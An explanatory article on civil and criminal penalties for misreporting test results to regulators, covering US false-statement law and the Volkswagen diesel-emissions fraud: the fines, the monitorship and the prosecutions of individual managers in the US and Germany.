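# Civil and criminal penalties for misreporting test results to regulators

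## What counts as misreporting a test result, and what penalties exist?

Misreporting a test result means giving a regulator a false or deceptive account of how a product performed in a test. Penalties range from loss of the product's approval to prison. They matter most under self-certification, where a product's maker tests it and reports the results to the regulator, because the regulator often has no other source for the figures. Carmakers and drug companies have worked under such systems for decades, and several recent laws have put developers of advanced AI models in a similar position.

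Regulators rely on manufacturers' own tests largely because repeating them all would be expensive. A manufacturer has to test its product anyway to design it, and an agency that repeated every test would need a second set of laboratories and engineers. In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model, and it applies by submitting its own emissions results. The EPA audits these data and tests some of the vehicles itself. For fuel economy, the EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing* says the agency confirms about 15% of results. The government's consumer guide, *How Vehicles Are Tested*, gives 15% to 20% and adds that manufacturers usually test pre-production prototypes. At least 80% of fuel-economy figures therefore come from manufacturers' tests without EPA confirmation.

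Drug approval depends even more on the company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Development & Approval Process* explains that a company tests its drug in animals and people, then sends the evidence to the agency. FDA physicians and statisticians review the evidence but do not test the drug themselves.

### Four kinds of misreporting

The FDA proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2010) that would have required companies to report suspected falsification in their studies. It defined falsification as creating, altering, recording or omitting data so that they do not represent what actually occurred, and it excluded honest errors such as transposed digits. The agency later withdrew the proposal in a notice that also covered *Use of Materials Derived from Cattle in Medical Products*. The definition is still a useful guide because the FDA based it on cases it had encountered. It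 covers inventing data, rigging a test and omitting bad results. Misreporting also includes stating a conclusion that the data do not support.

Invented data are the easiest to prove false. The FDA's examples include enrolling a subject who did not exist and replacing a laboratory measurement with a milder one. An investigator can compare the report with the raw records to check whether the patient existed. It is also easy to prove that the person knew the data were false, because nobody invents a patient by accident. But falsified data can be hard to detect. The Federal Register notice describes one clinical investigator whose falsified data reached 91 applications from 47 companies before the FDA found out.

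In a rigged test, the reported measurement is accurate, but the sample or test conditions misrepresent the product. A laboratory might add a substance to a specimen, or a carmaker might install a defeat device, meaning software or hardware that weakens the emission controls outside the test. A prosecutor therefore has to find a false statement somewhere other than the reported number. In US vehicle cases, it can be in the application for certification. Manufacturers must describe and justify every device that changes how the emission controls work, and the EPA does not certify cars with defeat devices, so an application that omits the cheating software is false on a specific point. Proving this takes engineers who can read the code or measure the car's emissions on the road, but their answer is usually clear.

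Omitting a test result is harder to penalize, because every sentence left in the report may be true. In the Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans told the government's debt collectors that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The justices held unanimously that a ban on "false" statements does not cover statements that are misleading but true. In an example from the argument that resembles a test report, a surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" is telling the truth even if 99 of the patients died. *Thompson* concerned a statute on loans and bank insurance, but the law firm Cadwalader, in *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability*, expects that it could affect similar criminal statutes. Much therefore depends on whether a rule requires the company to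 report all its results, because such a rule makes omitting a failed test nearly as easy to prove as inventing a passed one.

Unsupported conclusions are the hardest kind of misreporting to prove. "The drug is safe" is a judgement, and the FDA accepts that the agency and a drug maker may draw different conclusions from the same data. Companies also hedge their statements. In a statement attached to its applications for US certificates, Volkswagen vouched for its emission controls "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". To prove that such a statement is a lie, a prosecutor has to show that the people behind it did not believe it, which usually takes internal e-mails or a colleague's testimony.

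### The sanctions, from mildest to most severe

The mildest sanction applies to the product. An agency can demand a correction, and it can withdraw the approval if the company does not comply or if the application was unsound. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, after offering a hearing, if the application contains any untrue statement of a material fact. "Material" means capable of influencing the decision of the body that receives the statement. The rule does not mention whether the company knew the statement was untrue, so a company can lose its approval over an honest mistake. The FDA can also withdraw approval if the application does not explain why it omits a study the company sponsored.

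The EPA's motorcycle rule, which FindLaw reprints, is harsher. It allows the agency to treat a certificate as void from the start if the maker knowingly submitted false information that contributed substantially to the agency's decision. Every motorcycle already sold under it then counts as sold without a certificate, which is itself a violation. For small engines, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the EPA void a certificate just because the maker failed to keep records or send reports.

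A civil penalty is money owed to the government for breaking a rule, and it does not require a criminal conviction. Depending on the statute, an agency imposes it by order or a court imposes it in a lawsuit, on either a person or a company. The government generally has to prove only that a violation more likely than not occurred (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). Some statutes also require proof of knowledge. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* does so for false statements in generic drug applications, and sets a maximum penalty per violation of $250,000 for an individual and $1 million for a company. The ban on selling cars without a certificate has no knowledge requirement.

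Only a court can impose a criminal fine, and only on a person or company that has pleaded guilty or been convicted by a jury. Prosecutors must prove each element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including, for false-statement crimes, knowledge and, in most statutes, materiality. This standard applies to guilt but not to everything that follows from it. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, for instance, leaves the court to find the facts that determine the sentence, such as the size of the loss, on the lower civil standard.

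Debarment bans a person or company from a regulated activity. An agency orders it, often based on a court's decision. FDA's *Satish R. Shah; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994) concerns a research supervisor at the generic-drug maker Par Pharmaceutical who had submitted false production records to the FDA. A court had convicted Shah of making a false statement, and the debarment statute required the agency to establish little more than the conviction. The FDA barred Shah for life from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application.

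Prison reaches only individuals. A judge imposes it, on the same proof as a criminal fine.

This ranking reflects legal severity, not the harm to the offender. A company may lose far more from an agency's withdrawal of a best-selling drug than from a $1 million penalty, and a mid-career chemist may fear debarment more than a few months in prison.

### The false-statement offence, element by element

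The main US statute against lying to the government is section 1001 of Title 18, *Statements or entries generally* (U.S. Code). A model jury instruction, *False Statements* (Modern Federal Jury Instructions, 2022), gives the statute's purpose as protecting the work of government departments from "any type of misleading or deceptive practice". The elements of the crime are narrower than that purpose, and an invented case helps show when they are met. Suppose a company called Northfield Motors wants to certify a van, and the limit for nitrogen oxides is 70 milligrams per mile. Its laboratory measures 84, but an engineer writes 64 in the test report, and the company sends the report to the EPA.

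The statute applies to "whoever" makes the statement. *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress, explains that the word covers companies as well as people. Prosecutors could charge the engineer or Northfield, or both.

The matter must lie within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government, as it does here because the EPA decides whether the van may go on sale. The engineer does not have to know that a federal agency is involved. Several courts have applied the statute to false reports made to state or local bodies on matters of federal funding or regulation.

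The statute also requires a falsehood, which can take three forms: concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", making a false statement, or using a document that contains one. The figure of 64 easily fits the last two. The case is harder if the laboratory runs the van six times, four runs fail, and the engineer reports only the two that passed. "We ran two tests" would be false, but "In two tests the van emitted 66 and 68 milligrams" would be true, so prosecutors would have to prove concealment. According to *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*, in the Justice Department's archived manual, they must then show that the defendant had a duty to disclose the missing facts. The engineer would have had that duty if the EPA's rules called for every run, but perhaps not if they called for two valid runs.

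The engineer must have acted "knowingly and willfully". Acting knowingly means knowing that the figure was false, or deliberately avoiding finding out. A manager who tells the laboratory not to send the raw data and then signs the report could meet this test. Acting willfully means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An engineer who types 48 instead of 84 by mistake has committed no crime, even if the error seriously misleads the agency.

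Finally, the falsehood must be material. Courts ask whether it had a natural tendency to influence the decision or was capable of doing so. Reporting 64 instead of 84 is clearly material because it turns a failing van into a passing one. Had the laboratory measured 62 and the engineer written 61, a defence lawyer could argue that the difference was immaterial. The EPA need not have believed the number. According to another page of the manual, *Items Not Required to be Proved*, prosecutors do not have to show that the government relied on the statement, lost money by it or granted anything because of it, nor that anyone signed it or swore to it. A later correction does not undo the crime, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a very quick one may weaken the proof of materiality.

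The engineer faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Northfield's maximum fine is $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence, whichever is greater. The second limit makes the fine a serious penalty even for a large company. If the false figure brought in $40 million, for example, the fine could reach $80 million.

### Why prosecutors add other charges

Section 1001 is best suited to one person who tells one lie. It is harder to apply in a large company, where the employee who signs the application may know nothing about the cheating and the engineers who designed it may never write to the regulator. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging conspiracy, which requires proof that at least two people agreed on the scheme, that the defendant joined knowingly, and that one member took some step to advance it. They can also charge a conspiracy to defraud the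 United States, which means obstructing an agency's work by dishonest means, so that the case does not depend on the wording of one sentence in a report.

Fraud charges can also address the deception of customers. Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money by deception using electronic communications, and its usual maximum is 20 years in prison instead of five. Narrower statutes can fill gaps as well. As the Department of Justice describes it in the Volkswagen agreement, the Clean Air Act's false-statement offence expressly includes omitting material information from a required document, and its elements mention knowledge but not willfulness. For prosecutors, the drawback is that the maximum sentence is only two years.

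Obstruction of justice concerns what people do once they expect an inquiry. It is often the simplest charge to prove, because jurors don't need to know about engines to understand why someone deleted files. Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction and importing goods by false statements, but not to violating section 1001.

### How a company becomes liable

A company can know or intend something only through people. Under US law, a corporation is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior and the directors know nothing about it. Northfield would be guilty through its engineer even if its handbook forbade altering data. It would have a defence only if the engineer had acted for purely private reasons, such as hiding a botched calibration from a supervisor. Volkswagen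 accepted responsibility for its employees on these terms, and the agreement limits the admission to US law.

German criminal law applies only to human beings, so a company cannot be convicted of a crime there. The authorities can instead fine a company under the Act on Regulatory Offences (*Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz*) if someone in a leading position committed an offence that breached the company's duties or enriched it. Failure to supervise staff properly can count as such an offence. A forgery by Northfield's engineer would therefore not be enough in Germany unless the authorities could also show a lapse by someone in a leading position. The fine has a punitive part, which a 2013 amendment capped at €10 million for intentional offences, and a second part, with no fixed cap, that takes away the company's economic gain from the offence.

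## What did Volkswagen pay, and for which offences?

Volkswagen paid the US government $4.3 billion in fines and civil penalties for selling diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests. It spent about three times as much in the United States compensating owners and dealers and funding environmental projects.

The case is unusually well documented because Volkswagen admitted the facts. In 2017 it signed a plea agreement with the Department of Justice, admitting guilt on agreed terms. The agreement included a 30-page statement of facts, which the company had to promise not to contradict in public.

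### What the company did

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) was about to take full effect. Their supervisors concluded that they could not build a diesel that would both meet the limit and attract enough American buyers, so they had the engineers write software that recognised emissions tests. Regulators run these tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected this pattern, it switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the US limit.

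Some engineers objected to the software. In November 2006 they explained it to a head of engine development, who decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, rigged its larger 3.0-litre engine differently. That engine cleaned its exhaust by injecting a urea solution, and the software reduced the dose outside the test. Audi could therefore fit a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the boot, and drivers could go longer between services.

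The group sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015. For each model year, it sought approval from the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which issues its own certificates, without telling either agency about the software.

In 2012 some of the cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers kept the software and made it better at detecting tests. The cars now started in road mode, and the software also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during servicing and told owners and regulators that it improved the vehicle.

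In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements of three diesel cars. Two of them, both Volkswagens, had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted NOx. CARB and the EPA asked for an explanation, and for well over a year Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In August 2015, supervisors approved a script of evasive answers for another meeting with CARB. One employee ignored it and told the officials that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. Two weeks later, the company admitted using the defeat device.

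Volkswagen was still lying in November 2015, when it publicly denied having put forbidden software in the 3.0-litre engines. Audi admitted to the EPA 17 days later that the engines contained it.

Employees also destroyed evidence. In late August 2015 an in-house lawyer told engineers that the company was about to order staff to preserve documents on diesel emissions, and that they should check what they had. Several of them took this as advice to delete it. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

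### The three felony counts

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies on 10 March 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions* (2017).

The conspiracy count covers most of the misconduct. Prosecutors charged a single agreement to obstruct the EPA's work, defraud customers who thought they were buying "clean diesel" cars, and make false statements in documents that the Clean Air Act requires. The conspiracy ran from May 2006 to November 2015, so the count includes both the original applications and the false explanations that employees gave once regulators became suspicious.

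The obstruction count is much narrower and covers only the destruction of documents.

The last count, entry of goods by false statement, concerns the import of the cars. Customs officers rely on a label that the manufacturer fixes to the engine, rather than measuring emissions themselves. Volkswagen's labels stated that the cars conformed to EPA and CARB rules, and the company could not have imported the cars without them. The labels are convenient evidence for a prosecutor because each was a specific written claim, and employees who knew about the software knew that the claim was false.

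In exchange for the plea, prosecutors agreed not to bring further criminal charges against Volkswagen or its affiliates over the diesel emissions. The promise did not protect individuals, and prosecutors had already charged six managers and employees.

### How prosecutors arrived at $2.8 billion

The maximum fine for the conspiracy and import counts was twice the gain or loss. To choose a figure below the maximum, federal judges consult the sentencing guidelines, which are advisory rules for converting the facts of a case into a range of fines. Prosecutors calculated this range in the plea agreement. Volkswagen did not endorse the calculation but agreed not to contest it.

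Prosecutors started from their estimate of the financial loss that the offence had caused. They cut it in half, to $8.54 billion, because both sides risked losing a court argument about the size of the loss. The full estimate was therefore about $17.1 billion.

The guidelines multiply this base by a factor that depends on how blameworthy the company was, which they score in points. Every company starts with five points. Volkswagen received five more because the unit responsible had at least 5,000 employees and senior people in it had taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. Obstruction of justice added three, and cooperation and acceptance of responsibility took off two. The total of 11 points set the multiplier between 2 and 4, which gave a fine range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion.

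Prosecutors then took about 20% off the bottom of this range for cooperation. Volkswagen had collected evidence in several countries, arranged interviews with hundreds of witnesses, and reported the deletion of documents itself. It had not volunteered the original cheating, and prosecutors noted this too. The discount left about $13.8 billion. Finally they credited the company with $11 billion that it had already agreed to pay to American car owners and into a fund for reducing NOx pollution:

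$17.1 billion − $3.3 billion − $11 billion = $2.8 billion

The credit reduced the fine far more than the discount did, removing four-fifths of what remained. A good argument for the credit is that a dollar does more for the victims if it goes to them than if it goes to the Treasury. But the owners had a claim to compensation anyway, so the credit let Volkswagen count the same payment towards both their compensation and its fine. Under the same calculation, a company that had compensated nobody would have owed $13.8 billion.

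The agreement does not state the statutory maximum in dollars. For a single count, it would be $17.1 billion if calculated as twice the halved loss, or $34.2 billion if calculated as twice the full loss. The fine was about 16% of the lower amount and 8% of the higher one.

### How much of the fine was for the cover-up?

Judging by the charges alone, almost none of what Volkswagen paid was for obstruction. Under the agreement, the maximum fine for that count is $500,000, less than a five-thousandth of the amount paid.

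The three points for obstruction had a much larger effect. Without them the company would have scored 8, for which the guidelines set a minimum multiplier of 1.6 instead of 2, and the bottom of the range would have been $13.7 billion. After the same percentage discount and $11 billion credit, the fine would have been about $40 million. On this reading, Volkswagen owed nearly all of the $2.8 billion because documents were destroyed.

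That result depends on subtracting the credit last, so that it reduces the punishment for the fraud before the punishment for obstruction. If the credit is spread evenly over both, obstruction accounts for a fifth of the fine, or about $560 million. The two sides also negotiated the total, and prosecutors are unlikely to have settled a fraud of nearly ten years for $40 million. The cover-up probably cost Volkswagen at least several hundred million dollars, and possibly much more.

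Neither estimate includes the false explanations of 2014 and 2015, because they were part of the conspiracy count and carried no separate penalty. Those explanations also made the underlying offence bigger. In March 2015, for example, CARB approved the next year's 3.0-litre cars one day after Audi employees assured it that those cars did not have the problem.

### Civil penalties, probation and the monitor

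Volkswagen agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil penalties at the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, $1.45 billion of this settled the EPA's claims for selling cars with defeat devices and the customs service's claims for fraud at the border. The remaining $50 million concerned car loans and leases that a Volkswagen company had bought from dealers. The government alleged that some of these loans and leases, with the rigged cars as collateral, ended up in securities that federally insured banks bought. The EPA settlement also requires Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

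The plea agreement barred the company from deducting the criminal fine from its taxes or letting anyone reimburse it. It also put Volkswagen on probation for three years. During that time the company had to cooperate with investigators, commit no further crimes and report any evidence of new emissions violations or false statements to regulators. Shortly before the three years ended, its chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify that it had reported everything required. The agreement treated this certificate as a material statement under section 1001, so prosecutors would not have had to argue that it was material if it had been false.

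Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor, an outsider who checks that a company keeps the terms of its settlement. The company proposed candidates, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that prosecutors selected Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general. Volkswagen could not hire him for two years after the job ended.

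The monitor, Thompson, had to assess whether Volkswagen's compliance programme could prevent another fraud. Thompson could demand documents, visit sites and interview employees, and the company had to adopt Thompson's recommendations or propose an alternative in writing. If Thompson discovered that Volkswagen had installed a new defeat device or lied to an American authority about a vehicle, Thompson had to tell prosecutors, and in serious cases had to do so before telling the company. At the end of the monitorship, Thompson had to certify whether the programme was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations.

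The monitor gave prosecutors information from inside the company that the EPA had never had. But the mandate excluded Porsche, allowed the monitor to rely on Volkswagen's own audits where they seemed trustworthy, and did not include a new investigation of the original fraud. The monitor's reports were also confidential unless both sides agreed to publish them or prosecutors decided to. Buyers and other carmakers therefore had little way to judge whether three years of supervision had changed how Volkswagen tested its cars.

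### Punishment and compensation

The $25 billion that news reports often give as the American cost of the scandal is the most Volkswagen had agreed to spend, and it includes both fines and money for customers. Fortune (2017) reported that the company had committed up to $10.03 billion to buying back 2.0-litre cars and at least $1.22 billion to the 3.0-litre ones. Consumers received somewhat less, a total of more than $9.5 billion according to Insurance Journal's (2020) coverage of the Federal Trade Commission's final report on the settlements. Over 86% of the owners and lessees who completed a claim chose to return the car instead of having it repaired. Owners and lessees of 2.0-litre cars were due between $5,100 and $10,000 on top of the car's value.

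European owners received much less. In Germany, about 260,000 owners shared a settlement (Carrier Management, 2020) that works out at roughly €3,200 each. Italian owners waited until 2024 for a settlement of at most €1,100 each, according to Claims Journal's *Volkswagen Reaches $54M ‘Dieselgate’ Settlement With Italian Owners* (2024). The payments were lower partly because Volkswagen has never conceded that the software in its most common diesel engine was illegal outside the United States.

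Some payments are hard to classify. American states settled a mix of consumer and environmental claims, and Insurance Journal (2017) reported that ten of them obtained a second settlement for environmental claims the first had not covered. Fortune (2020) noted that nobody had calculated the American dealers' total losses, so it is unclear whether their compensation was adequate.

The German fine of €1 billion is the most ambiguous. Prosecutors in Braunschweig imposed it in June 2018, and Volkswagen accepted it (Fortune, 2018). The punitive part of such fines is capped at €10 million, so at least 99% of the total must have been a recovery of the company's gains.

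| Payment | Amount | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal fine (2017) | $2.8 billion | Punishment | Department of Justice |
| US civil penalties (2017) | $1.5 billion | Punishment | U.S. Department of Justice |
| German administrative fine (2018) | €1 billion | Almost entirely recovery of gains | Fortune |
| US owners and lessees, including buybacks | More than $9.5 billion | Compensation | Insurance Journal |
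| US dealers | $1.2 billion | Compensation | Fortune |
| German owners (2020) | €830 million | Compensation | Carrier Management |
| Italian owners (2024) | $54 million | Compensation | Claims Journal |
| US environmental projects | Nearly $3 billion | Environmental repair | U.S. Department of Justice |
| US states (two settlements) | About $760 million | Mixed | Insurance Journal |
| Worldwide total by May 2024 | More than €32 billion | All of the above, plus repairs, legal costs and other settlements | Claims Journal |

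The worldwide total is a Reuters figure and has probably changed little since. Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2024* lists no material special costs from the affair for that year. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the company recorded another €0.1 billion in 2025 and has stopped reporting diesel costs separately. Volkswagen has also tried to recover money from former executives, but in October 2026 a court in Celle declared the company's settlement with the former head of Audi ineffective, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

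Volkswagen could still be punished in France. The litigation notes in Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* disclose that the company has been under indictment in Paris since February 2026 for serious deception of customers and environmental offences. Volkswagen contests the charges, arguing that the €1 billion German fine already covered the cars sold in France and that European law forbids a second punishment for the same conduct. It says courts and authorities in Spain, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland and Portugal have accepted this argument. The German fine comes to less than €100 for each of the more than ten million affected cars outside the United States, compared with about $7,300 per car for the American fine and civil penalties.

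### Were the fines large?

The $4.3 billion in American penalties was large in absolute terms, and a senior EPA official called the sentence strong when it was handed down. The penalties made up about an eighth of the scandal's worldwide cost to Volkswagen, most of which came from buying back cars, repairing them and settling with customers.

The American fine and penalties were also small for a company of Volkswagen's size. They equal a little over 1% of the group's 2025 revenue, which the Volkswagen Group reports as €321.9 billion. The share was higher in 2017, when revenue was lower. Smith (2016), in *Volkswagen Confirms Its Biggest Annual Loss Ever After $18 Billion Hit*, put the company's basic operating profit for 2015 at €12.7 billion, so the fine and penalties took somewhat less than a third of one year's profit. At that rate, the whole affair has cost about two and a half years'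 profit. The €16.2 billion Volkswagen set aside in 2015 caused the largest annual loss in its history.

The Clean Air Act allowed a far larger civil penalty than the $1.45 billion settlement. For most of the period in which Volkswagen sold the cars, the maximum was $37,500 per vehicle, or about $22 billion for 590,000 vehicles. The settlement came to roughly $2,500 per car, about half of the smallest payment that the owner of a 2.0-litre car could expect on top of the car's value. A court might never have imposed the maximum, and the EPA settled knowing that Volkswagen was also paying a criminal fine and compensating owners. Even so, the agency accepted less than 7% of the maximum for a deliberate fraud that lasted nearly a decade.

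Volkswagen seems to have expected a settlement well below the maximum. In April 2014 employees gave a supervisor a presentation on what discovery could cost, including substantial fines per vehicle, but the company kept hiding the software for more than a year. According to the Volkswagen Group, the people handling the matter still thought in the summer of 2015 that the cost would be manageable and similar to that of other carmakers' earlier cases. An American law firm had advised them that the authorities had resolved such cases amicably. This account serves the company's interests because it helps explain why Volkswagen did not warn investors sooner. But if the account is accurate, the people deciding whether to confess gave more weight to the settlements regulators had accepted in the past than to the maximum penalties the law allowed.

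## What happened to the Volkswagen managers who were charged?

Only two people have served prison sentences for Volkswagen's emissions fraud: James Liang, an engineer, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who dealt with American regulators. Both were in the United States when authorities there took action against them. American prosecutors charged eleven others but never brought any of them to trial. German courts have convicted at least seven managers and sentenced two of them to prison, but neither has begun serving his sentence because their appeals are pending. Martin Winterkorn, who ran the company when the scandal broke, has never received a verdict.

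German news agencies seldom name defendants, so some rows of the table describe groups.

| Name | Post | Country | Charge | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Diesel engineer | US | Conspiracy | 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine | August 2017 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the US environment office | US | Conspiracy, Clean Air Act violation | 84 months in prison, $400,000 fine | December 2017 |
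| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive, Volkswagen | US | Conspiracy, wire fraud | No trial | Charged March 2018 |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive, Volkswagen | Germany | Fraud, market manipulation, false testimony | Provisionally discontinued because he is unfit for trial | Trial opened September 2024 |
| Jens Hadler | Head of engine development, Volkswagen | US | Conspiracy | No trial | Charged January 2017 |
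| Jens Hadler | Head of engine development, Volkswagen | Germany | Fraud | 4 years 6 months in prison, under appeal | May 2025 |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development, Volkswagen brand | US | Conspiracy and related counts | No trial | Charged January 2017 |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development, Volkswagen brand | Germany | Fraud | 15 months suspended, under appeal | May 2025 |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics, Volkswagen | Germany | Fraud | 2 years 7 months in prison, under appeal | May 2025 |
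| A former department head | Volkswagen | Germany | Fraud | 22 months suspended, under appeal | May 2025 |
| Richard Dorenkamp, Bernd Gottweis, Jürgen Peter | Managers in engine development and quality control, Volkswagen | US | Conspiracy and related counts | No trial | Charged January 2017 |
| Giovanni Pamio | Diesel engine manager, Audi | US | Conspiracy and related counts | No trial | Charged July 2017 |
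| Giovanni Pamio | Diesel engine manager, Audi | Germany | Fraud | 21 months suspended | June 2023 |
| Richard Bauder, Axel Eiser, Stefan Knirsch, Carsten Nagel | Engine managers, Audi | US | Conspiracy and related counts | No trial | Charged January 2019 |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive, Audi | Germany | Fraud by omission | 21 months suspended, €1.1 million payment | June 2023 |
| Wolfgang Hatz | Head of engine development, Audi | Germany | Fraud | 2 years suspended, €400,000 payment | June 2023 |
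| An Audi engineer | Audi | Germany | Fraud | Dropped in return for a payment | April 2023 |
| Herbert Diess, Hans Dieter Pötsch | Chief executive and supervisory board chairman, Volkswagen | Germany | Market manipulation | Dropped for €9 million, which Volkswagen paid | May 2020 |
| Defendants in the second and third Braunschweig trials | Volkswagen | Germany | Fraud | On trial | Since November 2025 and April 2026 |
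| Eleven accused in the fourth Braunschweig case | Volkswagen | Germany | Fraud | Eight dropped in return for payments, three on trial | Since November 2026 |
| Seven accused in the fifth Braunschweig case | Volkswagen | Germany | Fraud | One dropped on conditions, six on trial | Since November 2026 |

### The two men who went to prison

Liang, who lived in California, had worked for Volkswagen for 35 years and helped to develop the cheating software. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016 and gave prosecutors information about the scheme. According to DW, prosecutors asked for at most three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Judge Sean Cox in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months and fined him $200,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* also records two years of supervised release. Cox said that the fraud had "attacked and destroyed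 the very foundation of our economic system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017). Liang also faced deportation to Germany after his prison term.

Schmidt, by contrast, had no part in designing the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*, Schmidt admitted learning in the summer of 2015 that some of the cars contained a defeat device. Schmidt also admitted discussing with colleagues how to answer the regulators' questions without revealing it, and meeting officials twice that August to seek approval for more diesel cars while hiding the real reason for their high emissions on the road. Schmidt admitted obstructing justice as well, and agreed that the losses during this period exceeded $150 million.

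Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although Schmidt had been part of the conspiracy for a few months and Liang for almost ten years. The charges explain much of the difference. Liang admitted one count of conspiracy, which carries at most five years. Schmidt admitted conspiracy and a violation of the Clean Air Act, which carries up to two more, so his 84 months was the most the judge could impose. Liang had also cooperated early, whereas police arrested Schmidt in January 2017 at the end of a holiday in Florida.

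Schmidt's sentence is one of the clearest examples of a long prison term for misleading a regulator rather than for building the product used to cheat. Schmidt served part of it in the United States and was then transferred to Germany, where a court granted parole in January 2021, four years after the arrest.

### Why the other American defendants never stood trial

By December 2017 American prosecutors had charged eight people, and Fortune (2017) reported that five of them were still at large. Most of the five were at home in Germany, where the constitution forbids extraditing German citizens except to other members of the European Union and to international courts. American courts cannot start a federal criminal trial unless the defendant is present, so an indictment of a German manager who stays in Germany can remain open indefinitely.

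Prosecutors knew this when they charged Winterkorn. They filed the case in secret on 14 March 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018), and made it public on 3 May. Secrecy can help police arrest a suspect who travels unaware of the charges, but no arrest followed. UPI (2018) listed one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud. Jeff Sessions, then the attorney general, said the scheme "went all the way to the top of the company" and promised to prosecute the case fully. European CEO's *Former Volkswagen CEO charged over diesel emissions scandal* predicted that Germany would almost certainly not extradite Winterkorn, and Germany has not.

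The same indictment named five other Volkswagen executives (ABA Journal, *Former Volkswagen CEO is indicted in emissions scandal*). None of them has stood trial in the United States either. The constitutional ban did not protect Pamio, the Audi manager, because he was an Italian citizen. American prosecutors sought his extradition, but the German authorities prosecuted him themselves.

The practical penalty for these managers is that they cannot safely visit the United States or any country that might extradite them there. That may be a serious burden for an executive in an international business, but it is much less serious than seven years in prison, and it matters very little to someone who has already retired.

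The American sentences depended on where people were as well as on what they had done. Both defendants who appeared before an American judge went to prison. Neither had been on the management board or had the authority to withdraw the cars from sale. The more senior defendants remained in Europe.

### The convictions in Munich

German prosecutors could reach the people the Americans could not, but they took much longer. The Munich authorities, who handled the Audi case, arrested Stadler in June 2018 and held him for about four months. His trial began in September 2020 and ended in June 2023 with a suspended sentence of one year and nine months.

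A defendant given a suspended sentence stays out of prison if they meet the court's conditions. German courts can suspend a prison sentence only if it is no longer than two years. The court offered Stadler a sentence below that limit in return for a confession and a payment of €1.1 million. Hatz and Pamio also confessed and received suspended sentences.

Stadler was convicted of fraud by omission, which was narrower than the original deception. The court found that he had let dealers in Europe go on selling rigged cars after the scandal became public, when he had reason to suspect that the engines were manipulated. His position gave him a duty to stop the sales or warn buyers, and he did neither. The conviction did not require proof that he had ordered the software or had known about it when Audi applied for American certificates.

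### The trials in Braunschweig

Braunschweig's courts handle most of the cases against Volkswagen managers because the company's headquarters is in nearby Wolfsburg. The first large fraud trial opened in September 2021, and in May 2025 the court convicted all four remaining defendants. It sentenced Hadler to four and a half years in prison and Jelden to two years and seven months, both too long to suspend. The other two received suspended sentences.

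Neusser had held the most senior post of the four but received the shortest sentence. One likely reason is that he became head of development for the Volkswagen brand only in 2013, seven years after engineers had designed the software. A manager who inherits a fraud and lets it continue may be responsible for fewer cars and less of the planning than one who was there near the beginning.

None of the four sentences is final. The defendants have asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice to review the verdict for legal errors, and the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* reported in November 2026 that no decision was in sight. If the judges find a serious error, they can send the case back for a new trial.

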